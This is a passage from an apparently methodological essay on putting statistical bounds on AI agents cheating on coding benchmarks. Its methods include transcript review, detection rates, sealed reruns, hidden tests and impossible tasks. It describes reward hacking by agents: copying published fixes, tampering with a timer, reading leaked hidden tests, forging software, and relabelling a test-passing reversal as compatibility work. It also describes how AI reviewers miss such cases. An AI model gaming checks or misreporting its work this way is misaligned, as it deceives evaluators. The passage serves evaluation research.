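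Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series. Some of the surgeons had already recommended keyhole surgery as the method of choice, which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible based on a single series. By the same rule, if a reviewer finds no cheating in 25 transcripts, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 12%.

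The 5% is the chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains no cheating when the true rate is 3/n. If 20 evaluators each reviewed such a sample, on average one would find no cheating. If only that evaluator published, readers would see a clean review and not know about the other 19.

GPT-6 Astra had 0 violations on 96 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which gives an upper limit of 3.1% under the rule. Luo and colleagues report 3.85% because they use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% risk of error at the upper end. They also found no violations by Astra on 41 tasks from SWE Atlas TW, where agents write software tests, and the rule gives a limit of 7.3% for that result. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 2 of 48 tasks from the same benchmark, or 4%. This is below Astra's limit, so Astra's zero is no evidence that it cheats less than Sol on those tasks.

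Pooling the benchmarks lowers the upper limit on the violation rate, but the result is valid only if the evaluator pools all of them. Astra had no violations on four benchmarks and one on the fifth, or 1 in 413 tasks overall. With one violation found, the limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, which is 1.1% here. This limit applies to the pooled tasks, almost half of which come from one tool-use benchmark, and the rate on any single benchmark could be well above it.

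### Allowing for missed cases

A reviewer with a detection rate of d flags a randomly chosen transcript with probability r × d, ignoring false alarms. Replacing r with r × d in the derivation gives a new limit:

r = 3 / (n × d)

If a reviewer catches 60% of the transcripts that contain cheating (d = 0.6), the upper limit on the cheating rate rises from 1% to about 1.7% for 300 clean transcripts, and from 3.1% to 5.2% for 96 clean transcripts.

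Veterinarians use the same calculation to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. In a review of the available methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the chance of detecting at least one infected animal as 1 − (1 − p × Se)^n, where p is the share infected, Se is the test's detection rate and n is the number of animals tested. The detection rate has to cover the whole process. APHIS, the US animal health agency, notes that adding confirmatory tests to eliminate false positives makes the testing as a whole less sensitive. If an AI reviewer flags 90% of cheating and the people who check its flags recognize 90% of the real cases among them, the combined detection rate d is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

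Turned around, the formula gives the number of clean transcripts an evaluator needs, n = 3/(r × d):

| Claim | d = 1 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in under 5% of attempts | 60 | 75 | 120 |
| Under 1% | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |

At 90 minutes per transcript, one person could read 375 in a little over three months, but 3,750 would take nearly three years. A small team of human readers could therefore support a claim of "under 1%", but most evaluators will need AI reviewers to support a claim of "under 0.1%".

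Because n and d enter the formula only as a product, reading more transcripts can compensate for reading them less carefully. Suppose an evaluator has 300 hours. Careful readers who take 90 minutes per transcript and catch 80% of cheating can read 200 transcripts, for a limit of 1.9%. Readers who skim each transcript in 15 minutes and catch only 30% can read 1,200, for a limit of 0.8%. If the evaluator only wants to show that cheating is rare, skimming is the better choice, provided the 30% figure is right.

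That proviso is hard to meet, because skimmers probably catch nearly all blatant cheating and almost no subtle cheating. The formula must therefore be applied to each kind separately. If reviewers catch 90% of answers copied from the web but 10% of solutions written to fit the tests, 300 clean transcripts put an upper bound of 1.1% of attempts on the first kind and 10% on the second. No number of clean transcripts can put an upper bound on a kind of cheating that reviewers never catch.

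### Whether the rate is probably below the limit

Interpreting a 95% limit of 1% as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1% requires a prior, which is a judgment made before the review about which rates are plausible. If every rate from 0 to 100% was judged equally plausible, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/(n + 1), so this interpretation is almost exactly right.

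Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue against that prior. Their example is a new dye for medical scans, given to 167 patients with no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old dye was known to cause reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that rate lowers the limit to 0.11%. They consider it more candid to use such knowledge than to start from a prior that gives even odds to a reaction rate above 50%.

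The argument is weaker for cheating. Luo and colleagues measured cheating rates of 68% and 73% for two models on SWE-bench Pro, so rates above 50% can't be dismissed in advance as they can for a medical dye. Cheating rates have also changed too much between models for the previous model's rate to be a safe prior. An evaluator who uses a prior should report it with the result, because it may affect the result more than the transcripts do.

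Winkler and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn against using a cautious limit in further calculations. They describe a newborn who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false alarm rate is set at the upper limit given by the rule of three, her chance of having the disorder is about 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, her chance is 5%, so the cautious limit would have made her parents and doctors less worried than they should have been.

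Assuming the worst about a reviewer's false alarm rate can make cheating look rarer. Suppose an AI reviewer raises no false alarms on 100 honest transcripts, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 3%. It then flags 40 of 1,000 new transcripts. If it detects 80% of cheating, the corrected estimate of the cheating rate is 1.3% with a false alarm rate of 3%, and 5% with a false alarm rate of zero.

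### Why "rare" is easier to show than "none"

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, and that reviewers read 300 attempts at random and detect 80% of the cheating in them. Each of the ten has a 3% × 80% = 2.4% chance of being read and detected, so the reviewers miss all ten with probability 0.976^10, or about 78%.

The review would therefore find no cheating more than three-quarters of the time, even though cheating occurred. A clean result would still support the claim that agents cheated in under 1.25% of attempts, and the true rate is well below that. The reviewers would have to read about 3,200 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten cheating transcripts.

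Reading every transcript helps a great deal, but it still can't prove that no cheating occurred. If the same reviewers read all 10,000 transcripts, they would miss a single cheating attempt 20% of the time. If there were two attempts, they would miss both 4% of the time, assuming that missing one doesn't make them more likely to miss the other. Finding no cheating would therefore be good evidence against two or more attempts, but rather weak evidence against just one. Meletis and colleagues make a similar point about infections, where absolute proof of absence requires testing every individual with a perfect test, and no such test exists.

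Veterinarians handle this by claiming only that a disease is rarer than a chosen threshold, not that it is absent. They set this threshold, called the design prevalence, in advance and ask whether they would have detected the disease if it were at least that common. They also specify what counts as a case, and which animals and what period the claim covers. Poolside's statement that it found no "significant" reward hacking in its runs would be this type of claim if it included a threshold and a detection rate.

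One confirmed case of cheating in 300 transcripts refutes the claim that nobody cheated, but it doesn't settle whether the rate is under 1%, because the observed rate is 0.3% and the upper confidence limit is 1.6%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European report on disease surveillance, notes that if every test is negative, the prevalence is below the chosen threshold with a stated level of confidence, but that one positive test doesn't establish that it is above.

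### Repeated attempts at the same task

The rule of three assumes that transcripts are independent. Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task, and those attempts tend to have similar outcomes because any loophole in the task is available in all of them. Five honest attempts at a task with no loophole therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment, which vets need because cows in the same herd resemble each other. The design effect is

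D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

where b is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, from 0 (no more alike than attempts at different tasks) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of attempts by D gives the effective sample size. For 500 attempts on 100 tasks with a correlation of 0.8, D is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 500 attempts count as about 119. The limit rises from 0.6% to 2.5%, before any allowance for missed cases.

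A correlation of 0.8 would be unusually high for a non-communicable disease. According to Stevenson, correlations for these diseases usually lie between 0 and 0.05, and values above 0.4 are uncommon. Cheating could well be more clustered, since o3 cheated in every attempt at one RE-Bench task. Reviewers who find no cheating can't estimate the correlation from their own sample, because every attempt has the same result, so they have to take the figure from earlier runs in which agents did cheat.

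More attempts per task add little when the correlation is this high. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size cannot exceed 125, however many attempts are made. For Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the maximum is 111, so the upper limit on the cheating rate cannot fall below 2.7%. An evaluator who wants to show that a model cheats on under 1% of tasks like these needs more tasks.

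This adjustment is for claims that extend beyond the sampled tasks. If the benchmark consists of only those 100 tasks and the claim is only about them, the evaluator has covered every task and can use the ordinary 3/500. The same clean review can therefore support both "under 0.6% on this benchmark" and "under 2.5% on tasks of this kind". If a report gives only the first figure, readers may apply it to other tasks of the same kind.

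### Which transcripts to read

An evaluator who can't read everything has to choose, and the choice determines what a clean result is evidence for:

| Transcripts read | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all attempts | Cheating, successful or not, is rarer than 3/(nd) in this set |
| Random sample of passes | Fewer than 3/(nd) of the passes came from cheating |
| Attempts with odd scores | Cheating that the reviewers would recognize does not explain these scores |
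| Attempts at impossible tasks | The model rarely cheats its way to a pass when it has no honest way to get one |

Reviewers checking a benchmark score use their time best by reading only passes. Suppose agents pass 4,000 of 10,000 attempts. A random sample of 300 attempts contains about 120 passes. If reviewers miss nothing and find no undeserved passes among them, they can conclude only that at most 2.5% of all passes are undeserved. Reading 300 random passes would lower that limit to 1%. But reviewers would then not see the attempts in which the agent tried to cheat and failed, which matter for any claim that the model does not cheat.

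The sample of 96 passes by GPT-6 Astra was of this type. Luo and colleagues chose the tasks from the 731 public ones in SWE-bench Pro by stratified sampling, which divides the tasks into groups and samples from each. That would normally justify applying the 3.1% limit to all of Astra's passes on the public benchmark. But both of the older OpenAI models in the comparison had passed all 104 selected tasks. Either these tasks were unusually easy or the models' passes affected which tasks were selected, and in both cases a model might cheat more often on the rest of the benchmark.

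Reading transcripts with unusual scores helps find cheating, but it is a poor way to estimate how common cheating is. METR found many of its known cases by investigating anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and it warns that the frequency of cases in that collection is not a base rate. If a check of unusual scores finds no cheating, it is still hard to estimate the overall rate, because the check misses cheating that produces ordinary scores.

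Targeted samples can support a claim about rates if the evaluator knows how much more common cheating is in the targeted transcripts. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on a disease of deer, gives an example in which infection is five times as common in a high-risk group. To have a 40% chance of detecting the disease at a prevalence of 1%, inspectors need 50 samples if 10% come from that group, but 17 if 80% do.

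The saving depends entirely on the factor of five. If the supposed high-risk group is no riskier than the rest, those 17 samples have about a 15% chance of detecting the disease. For agents, the factor would have to be estimated from earlier cases, and a new model may cheat where the old one didn't. So it would be a mistake to add targeted transcripts to a random sample and divide 3 by the total. Reporting the two samples separately is safer.

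Impossible tasks don't have this problem, because any pass is either cheating or a fault in the task, and nobody has to read a transcript to notice it. If a model passes none of 100 impossible tasks, it cheats successfully on under 3% of such tasks. That is weak evidence about solvable tasks, where Roth and colleagues measured very different rates.

A random sample can represent only the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed an incident because one set of transcripts was not on its list. Attempts that crashed or timed out are often left off too. To put an upper bound on the rate of cheating in ordinary use, an evaluator has to sample ordinary use, because even a very large sample of test runs represents only test runs. Ordinary users give a model different tasks, often with no scorer, and the model may be less inclined to suspect that someone is watching.

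### Planting known cases

All of these limits need a value for d. The most direct way to estimate d is to hide transcripts known to contain cheating among the ones under review and count how many the reviewers find. The hidden transcripts should come from the same or a similar benchmark, and nobody should have used them to write the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers shouldn't know which ones they are, and each transcript should go through every stage of the review, including any human check of AI flags.

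If the reviewers find 45 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 90%. The 95% lower limit is about 80%, since reviewers with a true rate of 80% would find 45 or more about 5% of the time. Finding 9 of 10 gives the same estimate, but the lower limit is 61%. If the reviewers find all 50, the rule of three gives a miss rate of at most about 3/50, so the detection rate is at least about 94%.

An evaluator should use the lower limit on the reviewer's detection rate in the formula, not the estimated rate. With 300 clean transcripts and a detection rate of at least 80%, the upper limit on the cheating rate is 1.25%. Each of these two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

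Human reviewers become less alert when cheating is rare, so testing them on 100 transcripts with 50 planted cases would overstate how well they detect it. Including 50 cases at a more realistic rate of 1% would require 5,000 transcripts. As a compromise, an evaluator can slip a few cases into the reviewers' normal work each week and combine the results over several months. AI reviewers that judge each transcript separately don't lose alertness when cheating is rare, so an evaluator can test them on a set that is half cheating.

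### Comparing two reviewers

When a review finds some cheating, the overlap between two independent reviewers' findings can give a rough idea of how much they both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 confirmed cases and reviewer B finds 15, of which 10 are the same. B found 10 of A's 20, so B's detection rate is about 50%. If B's 15 cases are half of the total, the total is 30. In general:

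estimated total = (A's cases × B's cases) / cases found by both = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers found 25 different cases out of an estimated 30, so they missed about 5, and their combined detection rate is about 83%. With numbers this small, the estimate of 30 could easily be off by six or seven.

The bigger weakness is that the method assumes A's misses are unrelated to B's. Cases that neither reviewer can recognize always make the estimate too low. If the set also contained 20 such cases, A and B would report the same numbers, and the estimate would still be 30 when the true count is 50.

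The detection rates that Mohl and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how far the two-reviewer formula can underestimate the number of cases. GPT-5.4 found 70% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42%, and at least one of them found 75%, so 37% were found by both. For every 100 real cases, the formula would give 70 × 42 / 37, or about 79. An evaluator would conclude that the two reviewers had missed about 4 cases when they had missed 25.

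Two reviewers with different strengths should do better than two language models with the same instructions. One could be a person and the other a model, or one could read transcripts while the other searches network logs. But if even an ideal pair finds nothing, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate, so the evaluator has to go back to planting known cases.

### Re-reading cleared transcripts

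A third method is to have better reviewers slowly read a random sample of the transcripts that the first review cleared. This doesn't require known cases of cheating, and it can find kinds of cheating that nobody thought to plant.

Rereading a sample of cleared transcripts gives a precise estimate of missed cheating only if the sample is very large. Suppose a first review of about 10,000 transcripts confirms 20 cases, and a careful second reading of 300 of the cleared ones finds none. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the cleared transcripts, or about 100, could still involve cheating. The first review's detection rate could then be as low as 20 in 120, or 17%. The second reading is therefore good evidence that cheating is uncommon, but weak evidence that the first reviewers catch most of it.

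When a second reading finds missed cases, it can raise the number of known cases considerably. METR's MALT collection includes 8,229 runs in which METR had noticed nothing wrong but which nobody had checked by hand. Based on the runs that people did check, METR expects about 6% of these, or roughly 490, to be mislabeled. The errors could involve any of the behaviors METR was labeling, including giving up early, so most may not be cheating. But if a fifth were, there would be about as many undiscovered cases of cheating as the 103 natural cases METR had found.

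### Where to get known cases

METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks, in October 2025 because it had been using AI reviewers without a good way to check them. People have confirmed the 103 natural examples of reward hacking and have confirmed that another 1,014 runs are benign. The best AI reviewer caught 87% of the reward hacking at a false alarm rate of 5%, which METR estimated was about as much as its staff could follow up. With so few examples, the 87% figure could be off by six or seven points.

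Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster tampered with the clock instead, and the AI reviewer gave it a suspicion score of zero and praised its legitimate optimizations. METR also used other methods to find a few obvious cases that its reviewers had failed to flag in a real evaluation.

Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which Roth and colleagues released in August 2026, has more cases, and its labels are more reliable because they come from file logs rather than anyone's judgment. Its 2,225 transcripts come from five models working under five sets of instructions. It also includes a script that adds the same folder of planted answers to any task in the same format, so evaluators can produce known cases on their own benchmarks.

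Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 159 of the 359 runs in which agents opened the planted files, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. A reviewer could score very well on these runs just by searching for the folder's name, which would reveal nothing useful about other cheating. Roth and colleagues call the labels "sound but not complete", since the logs don't register cheating that avoids the folder. The set can therefore measure a reviewer's detection rate for this one act, but not its false alarm rate, because an unlabeled run that the reviewer flags may really involve cheating.

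Results on another public set show that familiar cases can be easy to detect. Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, hosts RewardHackBench, a set of 1,000 labeled attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Given written criteria, GPT-5.4-mini found 466 of 467 cases in which the harness had leaked help to the agent, and 366 of 370 in which the agent had exploited the task itself. When Stein and colleagues had the same model search the ForgeCode transcripts, it found neither of the two confirmed patterns. The conditions differed, since that search covered many transcripts at once, but the first result alone would suggest that the model misses almost nothing.

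Reviewers will probably detect a smaller share of cheating when it is of a kind nobody has seen before. Known cases are the ones somebody noticed, so they tend to be easier to spot, and evaluators write their reviewers' instructions with those cases in mind. Newer models may also have read the public datasets during training, which is one reason METR kept part of MALT private. Prompting a model to misbehave is a poor substitute for natural cases. METR found that prompting didn't work very well for reward hacking, and that prompted examples of deliberate underperformance were often obvious.

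One way to estimate the drop is to leave a known kind of cheating out of the instructions and see how often reviewers still catch it. Suppose they catch 90% of copied solutions when the instructions mention copying, and 40% when they don't. The 40% is the better guess for a trick no one has thought of yet. At that rate, 300 clean transcripts put an upper bound of 2.5% on the share of attempts with unforeseen cheating, compared with 1.1% for copying. Repeating the test with several kinds of cheating would show how much the guess depends on which one is left out. The lowest result may be closer to the truth, since Kezendirane's reviewer flagged none of the 25 attempts that used a trick its instructions didn't cover.

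## Checks that do not depend on reading transcripts

A transcript review covers only what agents did in the recorded attempts, however well evaluators know their reviewers' detection rate. Evaluators can also run the tasks again with the shortcut removed, attack the benchmark themselves, hold back some of the tests, or set tasks that no honest agent can pass. These checks also miss some cheating, but often for different reasons than a reader would.

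### Running the tasks again without the shortcut

In a sealed rerun, evaluators repeat the same tasks after closing the route agents could use to cheat. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes one that Cursor ran on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor sells a coding agent and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public scores are unreliable. But it also tested its own model, Composer 2.5, and published the unflattering result.

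Cursor first had an AI reviewer read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The reviewer saw the problem and the full transcript, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. Cursor then replaced each project's version history with a single starting point, blocked network access except to sites that distribute software packages, and reran the tasks. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

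The score fell much less than the amount of copying would suggest. Passes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), so if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, the sealed score would have been about 32%. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have earned about 41 of those 55 points, or three-quarters, without the shortcut. The original transcripts could not have shown this, because they record only what the agent did when the fixes were available.

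The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The AI reviewer was right about the 63%. If the true share was 50%, the model could have earned about two-thirds of the retrieved points anyway.
- Sealing cost the model no honest passes. If it did, even fewer of the retrieved passes depended on the fix.
- No task went from fail to pass in the second run, since such gains would hide losses.
- The seal worked. Jain calls the network control "best-effort", and other developers have seen agents obtain fixes through package sites, which Cursor left open. If that happened here, 73.0% is too high.

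*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct figure because it tracks individual tasks instead of the total score. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%, which is close to the estimate from Cursor's data. The paper also cites a separate repair of the benchmark in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the researchers blocked the leaks, while 15 failures became passes. Gains that would distort Cursor's figure are therefore probably small.

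An agent may still pass after sealing because it remembers the fix, and it may lose a pass for reasons other than a lack of ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In one, the instructions show a single space at the start of a line but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails while one that copies the original fix passes. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired, including 18 that every agent set-up had failed before the repair. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Some of the 14 points that Opus lost may therefore reflect faults in the benchmark.

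Cursor found that sealing lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, Composer ranked ninth of the 18 model settings that Jain lists before sealing and last after it. The size of these drops also depends on the instructions. Agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

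A sealed rerun that leaves the score unchanged is also a negative finding, and it can miss copying for two reasons. With 731 tasks, chance alone can move the difference between two such scores by about four points either way. Also, a model that copied every fix but could have solved the tasks without them would show no drop. The result for Opus 4.6 is therefore good evidence that copying didn't inflate its score much, but poor evidence that the model never copied.

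### Repairs that left another way in

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and tested each repair in two stages. First they rebuilt the task and replayed the agent's recorded cheat. If the replay no longer retrieves the answer, they call this "route closure". Then they ran new agents on the repaired task and had their judges read any passing runs. If none of the new agents reaches the answer by any route, they call this "empirical channel closure".

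In the first case, an agent had copied a fix from the version history of a SWE-bench Pro task. Removing the later history stopped this, and new agents then passed honestly. A settings field also identified the fix, but the harness never used that field. A maintainer who edited only that field would have appeared to repair the task without changing how it ran.

The second task, from a benchmark of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, required a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded a published description from a different place, so the researchers cut off the network instead of blocking particular addresses. Many evaluations restrict network access less strictly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, blocks five GitHub addresses and warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its fixes "may not be comprehensive". Epoch AI's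 *SWE-bench Verified* set-up, by contrast, allows no network access.

After the repair, one of nine new attempts at the robot task passed, and the judges found it honest. This pass is evidence that the repair did not make the task impossible. An impossible task would also stop agents from getting credit for cheating, but it would measure nothing.

In the third case, an agent reached the protected material after the first repair. The replay had failed, as it should, so a maintainer who stopped there would have declared the task sealed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. The researchers deleted the copy and ran at most eight more attempts, none of which reached the material. If each attempt still had a one-in-seven chance of reaching it, even eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. The deletion is therefore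 better evidence that the final repair worked than the clean attempts are.

### What an attack on the benchmark shows

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack ten benchmarks. Each exploit had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and do only what a model could do in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make a whole benchmark exploitable.

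These results show what agents could do. BenchJack could get credit for nearly every task on Terminal-Bench without solving it. On version 2.1 of the same benchmark, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations in 0% to 13% of the passed tasks they compared, depending on the model. So a near-perfect BenchJack score doesn't mean that published scores are false.

The repairs also showed that stopping a known exploit does not necessarily secure a benchmark. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost never worked. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Repeated rounds brought that share below 10% on four of the better-designed benchmarks, including two where it reached zero. An attacker with different ideas might still succeed, as an agent in Luo's third case did.

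Transcript reviewers can use a list of known loopholes even if nobody fixes them. Reviewers can search for each loophole by name, which should raise the detection rate for those on the list and leave it unchanged for others.

### Hidden tests

Evaluators can also hide some tests from the agent and run them after it finishes. In the calendar example, a function that returns the right answer only for 1900 would fail a hidden test for 2100. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests for each EvilGenie problem, up to ten. These tests caught little that the AI judge missed.

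Hidden tests failed some honest attempts and missed some partial solutions. Three coding agents together wrote 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The agents had cheated in seven of these, and three more used rules of thumb that worked only for some inputs, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code submitted a partial solution that passed all the visible and hidden tests. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

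Still, the method is inexpensive to run, and an agent can't change a test result by persuasion, as it might with an AI judge's verdict. On the clearly specified problems, no program that hard-coded answers to particular tests passed all the hidden tests.

But hidden tests are nearly useless against copied solutions. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a report on training coding agents, points out that a copied fix may work perfectly without showing whether the agent could have written it. SWE-bench Pro uses hidden tests, and they didn't stop Opus 4.8 from getting credit for fixes it had looked up.

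### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes tests contradict the written specification by altering one expected result or adding a test that conflicts with an existing one. It tells agents to follow the specification and to stop if they find a faulty test, so an agent that passes has put the tests ahead of its instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks altered so that one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. Stricter instructions reduced its pass rate from 92% to 1% on a set of short problems with conflicting tests. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, giving the model a way to flag the task for a person reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%.

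A pass proves cheating only if the task is impossible. The researchers discarded 8.8% of one group of altered SWE-bench tasks because the original fix, or no change, still passed. They didn't run this check on the short problems, which had no standard solutions. When they hid the tests from agents, the pass rate fell to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from flexible solutions that happened to satisfy the altered tests. Gabor and colleagues also argue that some of the "cheating" is agents correcting a wrong test, which breaks the rules but which a user might welcome.

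The passes are especially useful for measuring reviewers because they are known cases of cheating. The researchers gave two AI reviewers 2,371 passing transcripts from the impossible SWE-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% of them and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. On the short problems, they caught 86% to 89%. In one case that Opus missed, an agent wrote the correct behavior, then reversed it after the test failed and described the change as preserving compatibility with older code. Newer reviewers would presumably do better, although this kind of cheating looks like ordinary engineering.

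Impossible tasks test for only one kind of cheating. They have no published solution, so a model that never games a contradictory test may still look up answers on other tasks whenever it can.

### Does prevention make reading unnecessary?

Blocking agents' access to the published fixes nearly removes the need to read hundreds of transcripts for one narrow claim, that looking up those fixes didn't raise the score. Evaluators still need evidence that the block worked, and a network log kept outside the container is better evidence of that than a transcript.

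Prevention is not enough to support broader claims because it closes only the routes that someone has thought of. Dan and colleagues restricted agents' network access so that they could reach only the model itself. Some agents that could no longer download a piece of software forged a substitute, and their work passed when the scorer ran in the same container. Dan and colleagues caught this by applying each agent's submitted changes to a fresh copy of the task, where the forged software did not exist, and scoring it there. This regrading can't detect a forgery inside the submitted changes, so Dan and colleagues also inspect those changes and scan the transcripts.

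Prevention can also remove tools that agents use honestly. When CAISI checked how agents used the internet, they most often used it to install software. On security tasks, agents also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers. Blocking all of this could make a model look less capable than it is. Programmers rely on version-history commands every day, but the training set-up described in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) disables them and hides the history completely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a milder restriction that removes only the changes made after the task's starting point. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

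Finally, the score from a sealed run is little evidence of what agents would do if a new way to cheat appeared, as the searches for leaked answers in Gui's sealed environment showed. People who use these agents at work will mostly leave the network on. To predict behavior under those conditions, an evaluator has to observe agents that have the opportunity to cheat, or at least read what they try in a sealed run.

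Jain recommends both sealing and reading, and the evidence supports that. Luo and colleagues had to run new agents and examine what those agents had read to discover that their first repair of the third task had failed.

### Which checks to combine

Like a second reviewer, a second check adds most when it misses different cases from the first. No one has measured how far these checks overlap, but the way each one fails suggests some good pairs:

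| Pair | Why their misses should differ | What can get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript review and sealed rerun | A lookup that resembles ordinary work can escape a reader, but the score still falls if the agent needed it | Remembered fixes; unnoticed routes that stay open in both runs |
| Transcript review and regrading in a fresh container | Forged software loses its effect even if the transcript has no sign of it | Well-disguised forgeries inside the submitted changes |
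| Sealed tasks and hidden tests | Sealing stops copying, and hidden tests catch answers written for the visible tests | Partial solutions that weak tests accept |

The first pair best supports a claim about a score. If the reviewers find no copying and the score stays the same after sealing, copying could have inflated the score substantially only through a route that the reviewers missed and the seal left open. The pair gives weaker support for the claim that nobody cheated, because copying that the agent didn't need wouldn't change the score, so only the review could detect it.

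Other pairs of checks are less independent than they look. For example, a BenchJack audit and a transcript review may both miss a new trick if both start from lists of past cheating.

Evaluators who have the resources for only one sealed run and one careful review should usually read transcripts from the sealed run. Those transcripts will contain fewer of the known cheats, so reviewers will have more time to look for ways of cheating that nobody has blocked.
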